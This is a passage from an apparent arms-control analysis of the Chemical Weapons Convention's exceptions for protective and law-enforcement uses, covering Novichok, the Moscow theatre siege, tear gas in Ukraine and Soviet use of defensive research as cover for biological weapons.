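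A request for 40 kilograms would have to go to the single small-scale facility, where the inspectors' task is oddly narrower. Under Part VI, their aim there is to verify that the state has declared its production correctly and has not exceeded a tonne in total. The instruction to compare the quantity with the need is not repeated. The state still has a legal duty to keep no more than it can justify, but the inspectors have no clear mandate to check that it does. No facility could lawfully make 2 tonnes, whatever the reason.

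Britain, for example, has its single small-scale facility at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory in Wiltshire. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), Britain declared its Schedule 1 activities for 2024 in March 2025 and its plans for 2026 in August 2025, both on time. OPCW inspectors visited the facility in 2025 and left no unresolved issues. They have inspected British Schedule 1 production every other year since 2015.

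The British government also licenses anyone who makes, holds or uses Schedule 1 chemicals for research or medicine, with limited exemptions, partly to keep the country's total below a tonne. In 2025 it licensed 11 organisations, two of which were allowed to produce the chemicals. Britain declared only one Schedule 1 facility to the OPCW that year, so the two producers presumably worked below the 100-gram threshold. Through licensing, the government therefore knows about small laboratories that the treaty does not require it to report to the OPCW.

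### What members declare

At the end of 2024 there were 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states. Inspectors visited 11 of them that year, or 39 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent of ordinary chemical plants, by the OPCW's figures. An average Schedule 1 inspection took about 21 inspector-days, compared with about eight at an ordinary plant. Across all 200 inspections of declared sites that year, inspectors recorded no uncertainties, though 11 of the 200 raised issues that needed further attention.

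States also keep to the timetable fairly well. Twenty-one of the 24 met the October 2025 deadline for declaring their plans for 2026, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). Belgium, Finland and Serbia followed within five weeks, as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records. This is good evidence that declared sites operate within the rules, but only weak evidence about anything a state has chosen to leave out of its declarations.

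Article X(4) also requires every member to report each year on its national protective programme, with the stated purpose of making such programmes more transparent. These reports are meant to cover the whole programme, including masks, detectors and medical treatment, whereas the Schedule 1 declarations cover particular chemicals at particular sites. An outsider could in principle compare the two and ask why a state with a very small protective programme needed kilograms of nerve agent.

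In practice, many states do not report. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) lists 69 members that submitted information during 2025, just over a third of the 193, and 17 of these said they had no programme or protective measures. Only 165 members have ever reported. Some states classify their submissions, as China did in 2024 and 2025.

Six of the 24 states that declared Schedule 1 production plans for 2026 are not among those that reported on protection in 2025: Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Serbia, Singapore and South Korea. Some of their facilities may serve only research or medicine, but every member has a duty to report. The OPCW describes the rate of submissions as low and has repeatedly sent reminders. A state that files late or not at all seems to face little beyond another reminder, so for now the Article X reports add much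 less than the Schedule 1 declarations.

### The Novichok agents

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok family of nerve agents in the 1970s, and the programme was still secret while Soviet diplomats were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, helped to expose it in the Moscow press in 1992. The Russian authorities arrested and prosecuted him for revealing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. After Russia joined the treaty in 1997, it declared some 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons but never declared any Novichok agents. It finished destroying the declared weapons in September 2017.

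Less than six months later, on 4 March 2018, Russian military intelligence officers used one in Salisbury to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former officer of the same service. They threw away the bottle, and Dawn Sturgess, a local woman whose partner had found it, died on 8 July. A public inquiry under Lord Hughes concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin had authorised the attack, according to *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* (2025), a summary by the barristers at Serjeants' Inn Chambers. The inquiry also found that the poison was made in Russia and that the poison in the bottle most likely came from the same batch as that used on Skripal, according to Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*. Russia denies responsibility.

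The main failure in the Novichok case was that Russia did not declare its work on the agents. The scope of the exception was not at issue, because poisoning a former spy is not protection under any reading of Article II. Russia could have invoked the exception by saying that it kept small amounts of the agents to test masks and antidotes, and by declaring a facility for the purpose, but it denied having had a Novichok programme at all. The limits in Part VI depend on what a state declares, and inspectors do not routinely visit undeclared laboratories.

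Until June 2020, however, no Novichok agent was on a schedule, so the one-tonne ceiling, the limits on facilities and the yearly Schedule 1 declarations did not apply to these agents. A state that made them for protective work had only to meet the general test of purpose and quantity. A defence laboratory could have worked on them without telling the OPCW, whether or not its purpose was really protective.

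The gap did not excuse Russia, because Article III required each member, on joining, to declare any site designed or used since 1946 "primarily for development of chemical weapons", including laboratories and test ranges. This duty applies whether or not the chemicals appear on a schedule. A government might argue that an institute with many projects was not "primarily" working on weapons, but it could not plausibly make that argument about a programme whose purpose was to invent new nerve agents for the army.

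Syria broke the same rule. After it joined in 2013, OPCW staff spent years questioning its declaration. Under that pressure Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding four research and development sites, a production plant and work on six more warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the staff had raised were still unresolved. As in Russia, the hidden work was outside the system of permitted purposes, and concealing it did not depend on a broad reading of "protective".

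The Novichok case also shows how little the quantity limits can do against assassination. The drafters set them to prevent arsenals, and a poisoner needs only a tiny fraction of what even the 10-kilogram facility may make in a year. If Russia had declared such a facility and accurately reported all but a few grams of its output, inspectors could easily have missed the remainder. Any member can request a challenge inspection at any location in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The OPCW reports that no member requested one in 2024. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples, which could identify the poison but not the laboratory that made it.

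In November 2019 the members, including Russia, agreed to add three families of chemicals and one other chemical to Schedule 1, among them Novichok agents. It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). OPCW (2020) explained to members that the existing rules on declaring Schedule 1 facilities apply to the new entries. A state that now makes a listed Novichok agent for protective tests at an undeclared site is in breach, even if the tests are genuine. Russia declared no Schedule 1 facility for 2026, but that alone does not prove a breach, since Germany did not declare one either.

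The additions took effect in June 2020. That August the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. Doctors treated him in Germany, which asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW's laboratories found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed families but was not on the list. The ceilings and declaration rules for Schedule 1 therefore did not cover it, but it was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion.

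## What does the law enforcement exception permit?

Article II(9)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". This is the only permitted purpose that lets officials use a toxic chemical on people against their will. Every member also undertakes in Article I(5) "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". Soldiers therefore may not fire tear gas into an enemy trench, even though police may fire it at rioters.

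Article II(7) defines a riot control agent as a chemical, not listed in any schedule, that quickly irritates the senses or disables the body, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. CS, a common tear gas, fits this description. But the treaty does not define "law enforcement". In 1994, *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* asked, "Whose law? What law? Enforcement where? By whom?" The treaty also does not specify which chemicals officers may use for law enforcement other than riot control.

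### Which chemicals, and where?

The editorial traced the vague wording to a compromise. A minority of the negotiating states wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals that went beyond ordinary policing. Others wanted to allow only what the chairman's original draft called "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control", and to rule out anything like the use of CS in the Vietnam War. One state executed prisoners with toxic chemicals and needed a clause that let it continue. The negotiators faced an August 1992 deadline and had no time to agree on clearer wording.

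On the permissive reading, a state may use any toxic chemical outside Schedule 1 for law enforcement. The word "including" makes riot control only one part of law enforcement, and the drafters did not use the defined term "riot control agent" to limit the rest. They also expressly barred Schedule 1 chemicals from law enforcement, which would have been pointless if officers could use only riot control agents, since those are by definition on no schedule. The exception must also cover more than riot control agents if it is to permit executions with lethal chemicals.

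The restrictive reading relies on the types and quantities test, which applies to law enforcement as to every other permitted purpose. Article II(2) counts a chemical as toxic even if it causes only "temporary incapacitation", so a knockout drug counts as toxic even if it is meant to spare lives. If officers want to arrest or rescue people, a chemical likely to kill some of them is hardly of a type consistent with that purpose. The strictest version allows only riot control agents. Crowley (2016), in *Perilous Paths*, urged governments to adopt that limit as national practice.

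The strictest version is hard to reconcile with the wording on Schedule 1, but a more moderate one fits the text well. It would let a state use other chemicals for law enforcement as long as the type and amount suited the task. A state might then be allowed to inject a drug into one condemned prisoner but not to spray the same drug into a crowded room.

Australia and Switzerland led the states seeking agreement on the restrictive reading. In July 2015 the American ambassador, Robert Mikulak, urged other delegations to accept that developing incapacitating agents for law enforcement was incompatible with the convention. That December, Australia and 21 other states circulated a paper on the aerosolised use of chemicals that disable people by acting on the central nervous system (CNS). According to Crowley, states that had such weapons, or might want them, mostly kept quiet, so few have openly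 defended the permissive reading.

The second ambiguity is whether the exception covers law enforcement abroad. The chairman's draft applied the word "domestic" to both law enforcement and riot control, but the final text applies it only to riot control. A government could cite this change to argue that its forces may use these chemicals when enforcing the law abroad. The opposing argument is that a state can enforce law only where it has legal authority, and that soldiers fighting an enemy are not enforcing law.

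Peacekeepers come somewhere between the two. On 28 August 1997, four months after the convention took effect, American helicopters in the NATO-led force in Bosnia dropped tear gas on a crowd in Brcko while troops were evacuating international police officers. American troops used it again days later, when about 250 people with sticks and stones attacked them. According to Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’* (2020), the incidents made some other members reluctant to use tear gas on UN-authorised missions, and Britain refused to export it to the Netherlands for operations in the former Yugoslavia. The Bosnian cases look much more like policing than warfare, because the troops were facing civilian crowds. Whether the people affected are taking part in a war seems a better test than which side of a border they are on.

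### What states must declare

Under OPCW's *Article III*, a state must declare the name, structural formula and registry number of each chemical it holds for riot control, such as CS, and update the declaration within 30 days of any change. It need not report how much it has, where it keeps it, or what grenades and launchers it owns. OPCW's *Declaration of Riot Control Agents* (2014) records that the director-general asked the organisation's scientific advisers to examine an initial list of the agents that members had declared.

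No equivalent rule covers other law enforcement chemicals, so the convention requires less openness about them than about tear gas, even though some can stop a person breathing. A state that keeps an unscheduled sedative for hostage rescues does not have to disclose the drug's name or the devices for releasing it, as the 1994 editorial pointed out.

### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002, armed Chechen separatists took about 900 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre. At around 5 a.m. on 26 October, Russian special forces used an aerosol that sedated most of the people inside, then stormed the building and shot all the hostage-takers. They freed most of the hostages, but the chemical killed 125 hostages, or about one in seven, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. A 2021 US State Department statement, reported by LatestLY, put the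 number of dead hostages at 129.

Four days after the assault, Russia's health minister said the substance was based on derivatives of fentanyl, an opioid anaesthetic. He denied that Russia had used any chemical banned by the convention, and attributed the deaths to the hostages' weakened condition after three days of captivity. The government did not name the compound and, according to Crowley, was still refusing to do so in 2016. By then, British chemists at Porton Down had tested clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third survivor, and had reported finding two drugs of the fentanyl family.

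Russia had a serious legal argument. Its forces were ending a crime on Russian territory, the chemical was not on Schedule 1, and the hostage-takers had explosives and were threatening to kill everyone. A conventional assault might have killed more people. On the permissive reading, that would make the operation lawful.

The argument is weaker under the types and quantities test. An anaesthetist gives a surgical patient a measured dose and watches their breathing, but nobody can measure doses for hundreds of people of different ages and health who are breathing the same air. The OPCW's scientific advisers later said that these chemicals have a low safety margin as aerosols because they spread unevenly, people react to them differently, and the user needs them to work fast. The British Medical Association had concluded in 2007 that no existing agent could incapacitate people in a tactical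 situation without risk of death. The deaths in Moscow were therefore a foreseeable result of the method, though better medical care might have reduced their number.

Other governments reacted mildly. The White House blamed the hostage-takers for the deaths, and the American ambassador in Moscow complained mainly that more information about the substance might have saved some hostages. Few governments, if any, publicly asked whether the operation complied with the convention. Governments sympathized with a state facing terrorists, and the treaty contained no agreed definition for critics to cite. By 2021 the State Department was calling Russia's use of the chemicals "ill-considered".

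### The decision of December 2021

On 1 December 2021, nineteen years after the siege, the convention's members settled part of the question by adopting a decision at their annual conference that 52 states had co-sponsored (OPCW, 2021). It passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists the ten opponents as Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa were among those abstaining. About a third of the 193 members neither voted nor abstained.

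OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares that such use is "understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". A state can therefore no longer claim that using an aerosolised sedative to rescue hostages is permitted without contradicting the conference. Munitions and devices specifically designed to release these chemicals as aerosols to cause harm would be chemical weapons, and using them would breach Article I.

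The decision covers only aerosols, so it does not settle whether police may fire a sedative dart at one person, and it does not mention toxic chemicals that act in some other way. It also does not affect the other permitted purposes, so doctors can still use anaesthetics and a defence laboratory can still study an aerosol to protect people from it. The conference based its understanding on the current state of science and asked the scientific advisers to keep reviewing it, so a government that developed a safer drug could ask members to reconsider.

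It is less certain whether the decision binds the ten states that opposed it. It did not amend the treaty, and under the general law of treaties a later agreement on what a text means carries full weight only if it reflects the agreement of the parties. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* comments that the opponents may not feel constrained. The supporters can reply that the decision created no new duty and only spells out a rule in Article II that has always bound every member. The OPCW's staff will probably follow the conference's interpretation, and any state that repeated the Moscow operation would have to justify rejecting a reading that 85 members supported.

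The American claim that the vote effectively ended the exemption, which LatestLY also reported, therefore goes too far. The State Department supported the decision by arguing that some countries were using the law enforcement exception to conceal offensive work. Its *Condition 10(C) Report* on compliance named Iran and Russia as the countries of concern, and both voted against the decision. Their votes fit the American suspicion but do not prove it, since a state might also object to a majority reinterpreting a treaty. The decision also added no declarations or inspections that would reveal whether any country had stopped such work.

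### Executive Order 11850

The United States, which led the campaign against sedative aerosols, interprets the rules on tear gas more permissively than almost any other member. In Executive Order 11850 of 8 April 1975, President Gerald Ford promised that American forces would not be the first to use riot control agents in a war, but he kept an exception for defensive uses that save lives. The order, which Arms Control Law reproduces, gives four examples:

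- controlling riots, including riots by prisoners of war, in areas under direct American military control;
- responding to attacks in which the enemy uses civilians as a screen;
- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers or escaping prisoners in remote areas;
- protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitaries.

The president must approve any such use in advance. When the Senate consented to the convention in April 1997, it forbade the president to change the order. It also required him to certify that the convention did not restrict the use of riot control agents, even against combatants, in certain peacekeeping missions and in conflicts to which the United States was not a party.

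The first example is the easiest to defend, because guards have legal authority over their prisoners and putting down a prison riot is ordinary law enforcement. The second is much harder to defend, because the gas would fall on an enemy during an attack. Article I(5) has no exception for defensive or humane methods of warfare, even though an officer could fairly argue that tear gas would spare civilians whom bullets might kill. Article XXII also does not allow reservations to the convention's articles.

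In 2006 a Pentagon official, Joseph Benkert, told a Senate subcommittee that under American policy "riot control agents are not chemical weapons", and described how troops train to use them. Article I(5) offers this policy some support because it singles out riot control agents, which could imply that the general ban on chemical weapons does not cover them. The 1994 editorial instead treated the article as an extra safeguard. That interpretation is better, because Article II(2) puts chemicals that disable temporarily in the same category as those that kill. Arms Control Law describes the United States as alone in its position.

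The United States seems to have made little use of the freedom it claims. Arms Control Law reported no known military use after the Bosnian incidents, though Crowley mentions an allegation that American forces used riot control agents to clear caves in Afghanistan. He also mentions a similar allegation about Turkish forces fighting Kurdish groups, and notes that no member publicly challenged either alleged use at the OPCW.

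### Tear gas at the front in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine has put far more strain on Article I(5). The Kyiv Independent reported that in 2024 the OPCW still considered the accusations from both sides "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine then began asking the OPCW for technical help with particular incidents.

The first was on 20 September 2024, when Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone and then something landing in their trench. The soldier who went to look found a grenade and noticed a pungent smell. His eyes watered for about five minutes and his nose was blocked for about twenty. Ukrainian investigators collected the grenade and soil samples two days later. An OPCW team interviewed witnesses, checked the dates and locations recorded in the photographs and videos, and confirmed that the chain of custody was intact. Two laboratories independently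 found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it, according to OPCW (2024).

Two more reports followed. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* describes OPCW findings from three incidents in October 2024, all involving CS. OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) covers a drone that Ukrainian guards shot at near Mariivka on 28 February 2025. Laboratories found CS in the two grenades beside it and, at very low levels, on its frame. One witness had intercepted the drone's camera feed and recognised power lines that cross the Dnieper towards the Russian-held nuclear plant.

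Tear gas can be deadly on a battlefield when combined with other weapons. Western intelligence services found that Russian forces were using it to drive soldiers out of their trenches and shoot them, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent, and imposed sanctions, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*.

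The OPCW's three reports identify the chemical but not who used it. In July 2025 Ukraine (2025) asked the director-general to take steps towards a mechanism that could name those responsible, and in November 2026 it was still calling on the OPCW to do so. Ukraine also carried out its own investigation of the Illinka incident, which concluded that Russian forces had dropped the grenade. The OPCW circulated the Ukrainian report that month and found the procedures consistent with its standards. On 19 November prosecutors named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect, but no court has tried him. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven chemical grenades on border guards between September 2024 and January 2025, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026).

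On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents as weapons, and asked for the OPCW's mechanisms to be used to identify the perpetrators. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that Ukraine has counted 14,000 cases of Russian forces using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals. The three OPCW reports cover only five incidents. The evidence that CS reached Ukrainian positions is very strong. The evidence that Russian forces put it there is also good, though the attribution comes from Ukraine, a party to the war.

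Russia denies using prohibited munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy said the Illinka report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The Russian mission had earlier argued, in a statement carried by TASS, that technical assistance does not give the OPCW a mandate to investigate. Moscow now expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026) in the newspaper *Izvestia*. Russia disputes the facts and the OPCW's powers here, but does not claim that using tear gas in a trench is lawful. Article I(5) seems clear enough that a government accused of breaking it would rather deny the act than reinterpret the rule, whereas after the theatre siege Russia could say that the convention allowed what it had done.

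### Stocks, training and delivery equipment

The ban on use in war is clear, but the law enforcement exception lets states keep the means of breaking it. A research exception can work with small quantities in a few laboratories, because testing a mask takes little agent and no munitions. Police who are allowed to use tear gas, by contrast, need a supply of it, grenades and launchers to release it, and officers who have practised with them. The Russian special forces must likewise have had their aerosol and a way of releasing it before the gunmen entered the theatre.

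The types and quantities test is also much weaker when the permitted purpose is to use the chemical. At a declared protective facility, inspectors can notice that half a kilogram of nerve agent is missing. With tear gas they have no declared quantity to check against, because states declare only which chemicals they hold, not how much. A large country can plausibly say that its police need enormous amounts, and it doesn't have to change its declaration if it sends some of the grenades to the front.

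Equipment gives outsiders better evidence of a state's purpose, since some devices make no sense for policing. Crowley reports that Russian companies developed mortar and artillery munitions filled with riot control agents, as well as 500-kilogram cluster bombs, though it is not known whether production continued after 2009. At an arms fair in Cape Town in 2010, private researchers found a Turkish state-owned company promoting a 120-millimetre mortar round filled with CS, with a range of about eight kilometres. Turkey's ambassador to the OPCW accepted that the convention prohibited such rounds, and Turkey later reported destroying those that remained. As of 2016, the OPCW had no procedure for deciding which delivery devices were unsuitable for law enforcement.

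## How did the Soviet Union use defensive work as cover?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, just as its leaders were starting a large expansion of the programme the treaty required them to end. When outsiders asked why an institute was working secretly with dangerous pathogens, staff could say they were preparing defences against biological attack. The answer was believable because the country did have a defence programme, with its own institutes, money and results.

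Nearly everything known about how the Soviet Union used defensive work as cover comes from scientists who worked in the nominally civilian part of the offensive programme. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the official records are still secret, and that the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg published the fullest history of the programme in 2012. The former scientists they interviewed were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions, so accounts of the decision to expand the programme rely heavily on second-hand reports and inference.

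### The decision to expand

By the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons programme was four decades old and doing badly. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's, had kept genetics out of Soviet laboratories for a generation, and many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, a biologist who later held a senior post in the programme, recalled that the military command had considered closing it.

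Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov did the most to revive the Soviet biological weapons program. Ovchinnikov, a chemist in his thirties, became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970 and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. He saw that Western biologists were learning to move genes between organisms and that Soviet laboratories were falling far behind. Smirnov, a physician and former health minister, had overseen the military's biological work since the 1950s and needed an argument against the officers who wanted to end it.

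According to Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who later defected, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik never read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends in the academy. Alibek and Handelman (1999) write in *Biohazard* that Ovchinnikov approached the Defence Ministry in 1972, and that he gave the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, private lectures on genetics. Ken Alibek was the deputy head of Biopreparat until he left for the United States in 1992, but he was a student during these events.

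The largest known violation of the convention began partly as a bid for research funds. Ovchinnikov does not seem to have cared much about weapons. Several former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he saw them as a way to gain influence and direct money to the researchers he favoured. He is reported to have said, though the story may be apocryphal, that the Central Committee would pay for nothing if scientists offered it ten drugs, but would give full support if they offered one weapon. Zilinskas calls this tactic "playing the military card".

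The generals had their own reasons to agree. They thought the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, they had fought China on the border in 1969, and they habitually copied any new American technology. Brezhnev left most military questions to the Defence Ministry. Once officials knew he favoured a plan, they were expected to carry it out without debate.

Supporters of the expansion could also argue that the Americans were cheating. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, journalists watched the United States destroy its stocks, but Soviet officials were unimpressed. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were being converted into a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. Officers of the KGB, the security service, told scientists in secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing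 biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In 1970 an American army journal had printed an article about weapons that might exploit inherited differences between populations, and in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea.

The United States had encouraged this belief. In the late 1960s, American officials fed Moscow false hints of a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 history, reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". They suggest it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The evidence for this is thin. The available Politburo papers do not mention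 the false hints, and none of the two historians' informants had heard of them.

It is also unclear how many influential people believed the accusation. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known from their own reports that the American programme had closed, but may not have told the officers and officials below them. He also thinks Smirnov probably used the accusation to win over doubters, though no document confirms this. Many scientists and military planners probably did believe it, and it was at least useful to the men who wanted the Soviet programme.

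The government made its decision sometime between 1969 and 1971, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. A top secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, promoted the same science in medicine, farming and industry. Alibek and Handelman date Biopreparat's founding to 1973, while others give 1974. On either date, the Soviet Union had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it.

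### Who ran the programme

In the 1970s, the Soviet leadership put the Defence Ministry's 15th Main Directorate in charge of both offensive and defensive biological work, so the officers who needed to know what a defence institute had learned about a pathogen were also commissioning weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Russia Biological Overview*, Yakov Fishman, the army's chemical warfare chief, had recommended in 1928 that separate organisations handle the two tasks. The government instead gave both to his own agency.

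The directorate had military institutes in Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat was formally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, but its weapons institutes followed the directorate's orders. It had more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The main ones were a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and research institutes at Obolensk and Lyubuchany near Moscow, in Leningrad, and at Koltsovo in Siberia.

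The main offensive programme, Ferment (Russian for "enzyme"), targeted people. A parallel programme under the Agriculture Ministry, Ekology, developed weapons against livestock and crops. Alibek and Handelman write that the ministry put many of its facilities in the middle of towns to hide their military connection. As a boy, Alibek played in one of them, an abandoned factory across the street from his home in Alma-Ata, and he learned what it had made only years later, from old reports.

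Estimates of the programme's size depend on who counts as part of it. Alibek and Handelman give a total of more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s, about 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. This includes everyone in research, testing, production and equipment design, including many who did not know what their work was for. At Koltsovo, only about 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know the institute's offensive purpose. Alibek's memory is also not always reliable. He describes a plan in 1988 to arm SS-18 missiles with disease agents, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that no such system was ever completed or tested. Still, nobody disputes that the programme was enormous. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, estimates that at its peak it was probably more than ten times the size of the American programme before 1969.

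### A real defence programme

Problem 5 took its name from the fifth in a series of "problem commissions" on dangerous diseases, which the Soviet Health Ministry and the Academy of Medical Sciences set up starting in the 1950s. The first three worked mainly on plague, which is endemic among wild rodents in parts of the former Soviet Union, and the fourth on cholera. The fifth was responsible for protecting the population from exotic diseases and biological weapons. It had its headquarters at the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, and much of its work went to the anti-plague system, a national network of institutes and field stations that studied and contained outbreaks.

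Civilians did the work, but the military decided what they should do. The Defence Ministry sent orders to a directorate of the Health Ministry, which passed them to the commission at Gamaleya. The commission, headed by generals, chose the laboratories. When a laboratory finished, one of three leading institutes reviewed the results and sent the report back up the same chain.

The commission's laboratories did useful defensive research. In one project, code-named Lamp, an institute tested Soviet antibiotics and those commonly used in the West against bacteria that an enemy might use. Scientists in Almaty spent years on a better plague vaccine, which went into production but was withdrawn a year later because of its side effects. Before the 1980 Moscow Olympics, the commission had institutes prepare tests and treatments for exotic diseases that officials worried visitors might bring in. The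 anti-plague system also trained mobile teams of about 20 people who could set up a laboratory within hours of a suspected attack. The teams helped contain cholera outbreaks in Georgia in the 1970s.

All of this was lawful under the convention, yet the Soviet government classified Problem 5 top secret. Most of the scientists who worked on it did not know they were part of a biological defence effort, and institute directors sometimes spent hours translating coded orders into language they could show their staff. More than 30 volumes of its research went into a restricted collection at Gamaleya. When a former director of the institute tried in the mid-1990s to declassify parts of the collection, such as decontamination methods, a general objected and the volumes stayed closed.

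Zilinskas finds it ironic that the Soviet Union published so little about work that international law allowed. The more important Problem 5 sites had high concrete walls, Interior Ministry troops at the gates and a resident KGB department. Intended or not, this secrecy would have made it hard for an outside observer to tell a real defence institute from a weapons institute. If the government had published its defensive research, foreign experts would have had some idea of what a Soviet defence programme looked like and could have asked why other institutes differed from it.

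### How the legend worked

Soviet officials gave every secret activity a peaceful or defensive cover story, which they called a legend. The public legend for a Biopreparat institute was that it did civilian research, and a small part of its work was civilian. Anyone who learned that it also handled dangerous pathogens would hear a second legend, that it was doing secret work on defence. Only people with a special clearance, known as F, knew about the weapons.

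If an outsider discovered a Biopreparat laboratory working with a dangerous virus under Ferment, the legend, in Zilinskas's example, would be that the laboratory was developing a vaccine. Calling the work defensive explained the virus, the armed guards and the army officers, and gave staff a reason to refuse further questions. The civilian story alone would not have been enough, because a drug company has no obvious need for guards or officers.

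Biopreparat scientists had to know about Problem 5 because it was their cover. Problem 5 scientists, with the possible exception of some institute directors, knew nothing about Ferment. This protected the secret, because a defence scientist who talked too freely could reveal only lawful work and could honestly deny knowing of anything else.

The cover story, or "legend," served different purposes for different audiences, and with provincial officials it discouraged questions. These officials had some reason to be curious about a large, guarded new institute on their territory. One former Biopreparat scientist told Zilinskas's team that an official who asked what went on there would be told that the research was defensive and therefore secret. The official usually could not press further, because he had no authority over military secrets and asking again might have drawn the KGB's attention.

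Most employees did not need a detailed cover story, because managers divided the work so finely that few people could see its purpose. Most of those who carried out tasks for Ferment and Ekology did not know about the programmes as a whole. Some may have not known because they did not ask, and Domaradskij thought that one would have to be very naive not to realise what the work was for. Officers in Biopreparat also concealed their military rank. Alibek, an army colonel, never wore his uniform and carried two identity documents, one of which described him as a civilian employee.

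KGB briefings gave those who did realise a different defensive justification, which was that the Americans were building biological weapons and so Soviet scientists had to build them too. The BWC had ruled out weapons held for retaliation, but few in Biopreparat could have pointed this out. Its scientists later said that nobody had told them about the convention, and *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had taken effect but did not print its article setting out the ban. Scientists at the military institutes did learn of the convention, but they were also told that the Americans were breaking it.

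Foreign scientists saw the open side of Soviet biology. Many medical institutes whose staff could publish abroad and receive foreign visitors also had one to three laboratories for Problem 5, which nobody could enter without clearance. Anti-plague scientists published some of their research, including studies of established vaccines, but never described it as defence work. A visitor might therefore discuss real public health problems with competent researchers and have no reason to suspect other work. Ovchinnikov had many contacts in the West, where he was known for his excellent published chemistry.

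Soviet officials also deceived their own leadership. In May 1990, after Britain and the United States had protested privately, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, describes the letter as very selective and as evidence that Soviet officials lied to one another as well as to the world. How much Gorbachev knew before then is unclear. Some officials who repeated the defensive story abroad may therefore have only partly known what they were hiding.

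### What the defence institutes supplied

Problem 5 also contributed directly to the weapons programme. Anti-plague scientists collected microbes on field expeditions in regions where dangerous diseases occur naturally. They had orders to inform Biopreparat and the Defence Ministry whenever they found an especially virulent strain. Defence Ministry analysts followed all the research at anti-plague institutes and asked the Health Ministry for whatever material interested them, which saved the weapons laboratories from repeating basic studies. The KGB sometimes stole material instead. Its officers broke into the office safe of a scientist at the anti-plague institute in Rostov and took his handwritten notes on genetic research.

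The closest cooperation Zilinskas describes was with the anti-plague institute in Volgograd. A 1971 decree had made it a dedicated Problem 5 facility, but between 1983 and 1990 it worked with the Biopreparat institutes at Lyubuchany and Obolensk on two animal diseases that people can also catch. Volgograd provided the bacteria and methods for growing them, and Obolensk turned them into weapons. Zilinskas concludes that Volgograd probably did more than supply material. By then it was mainly working for the offensive programme, and its defensive past served as cover.

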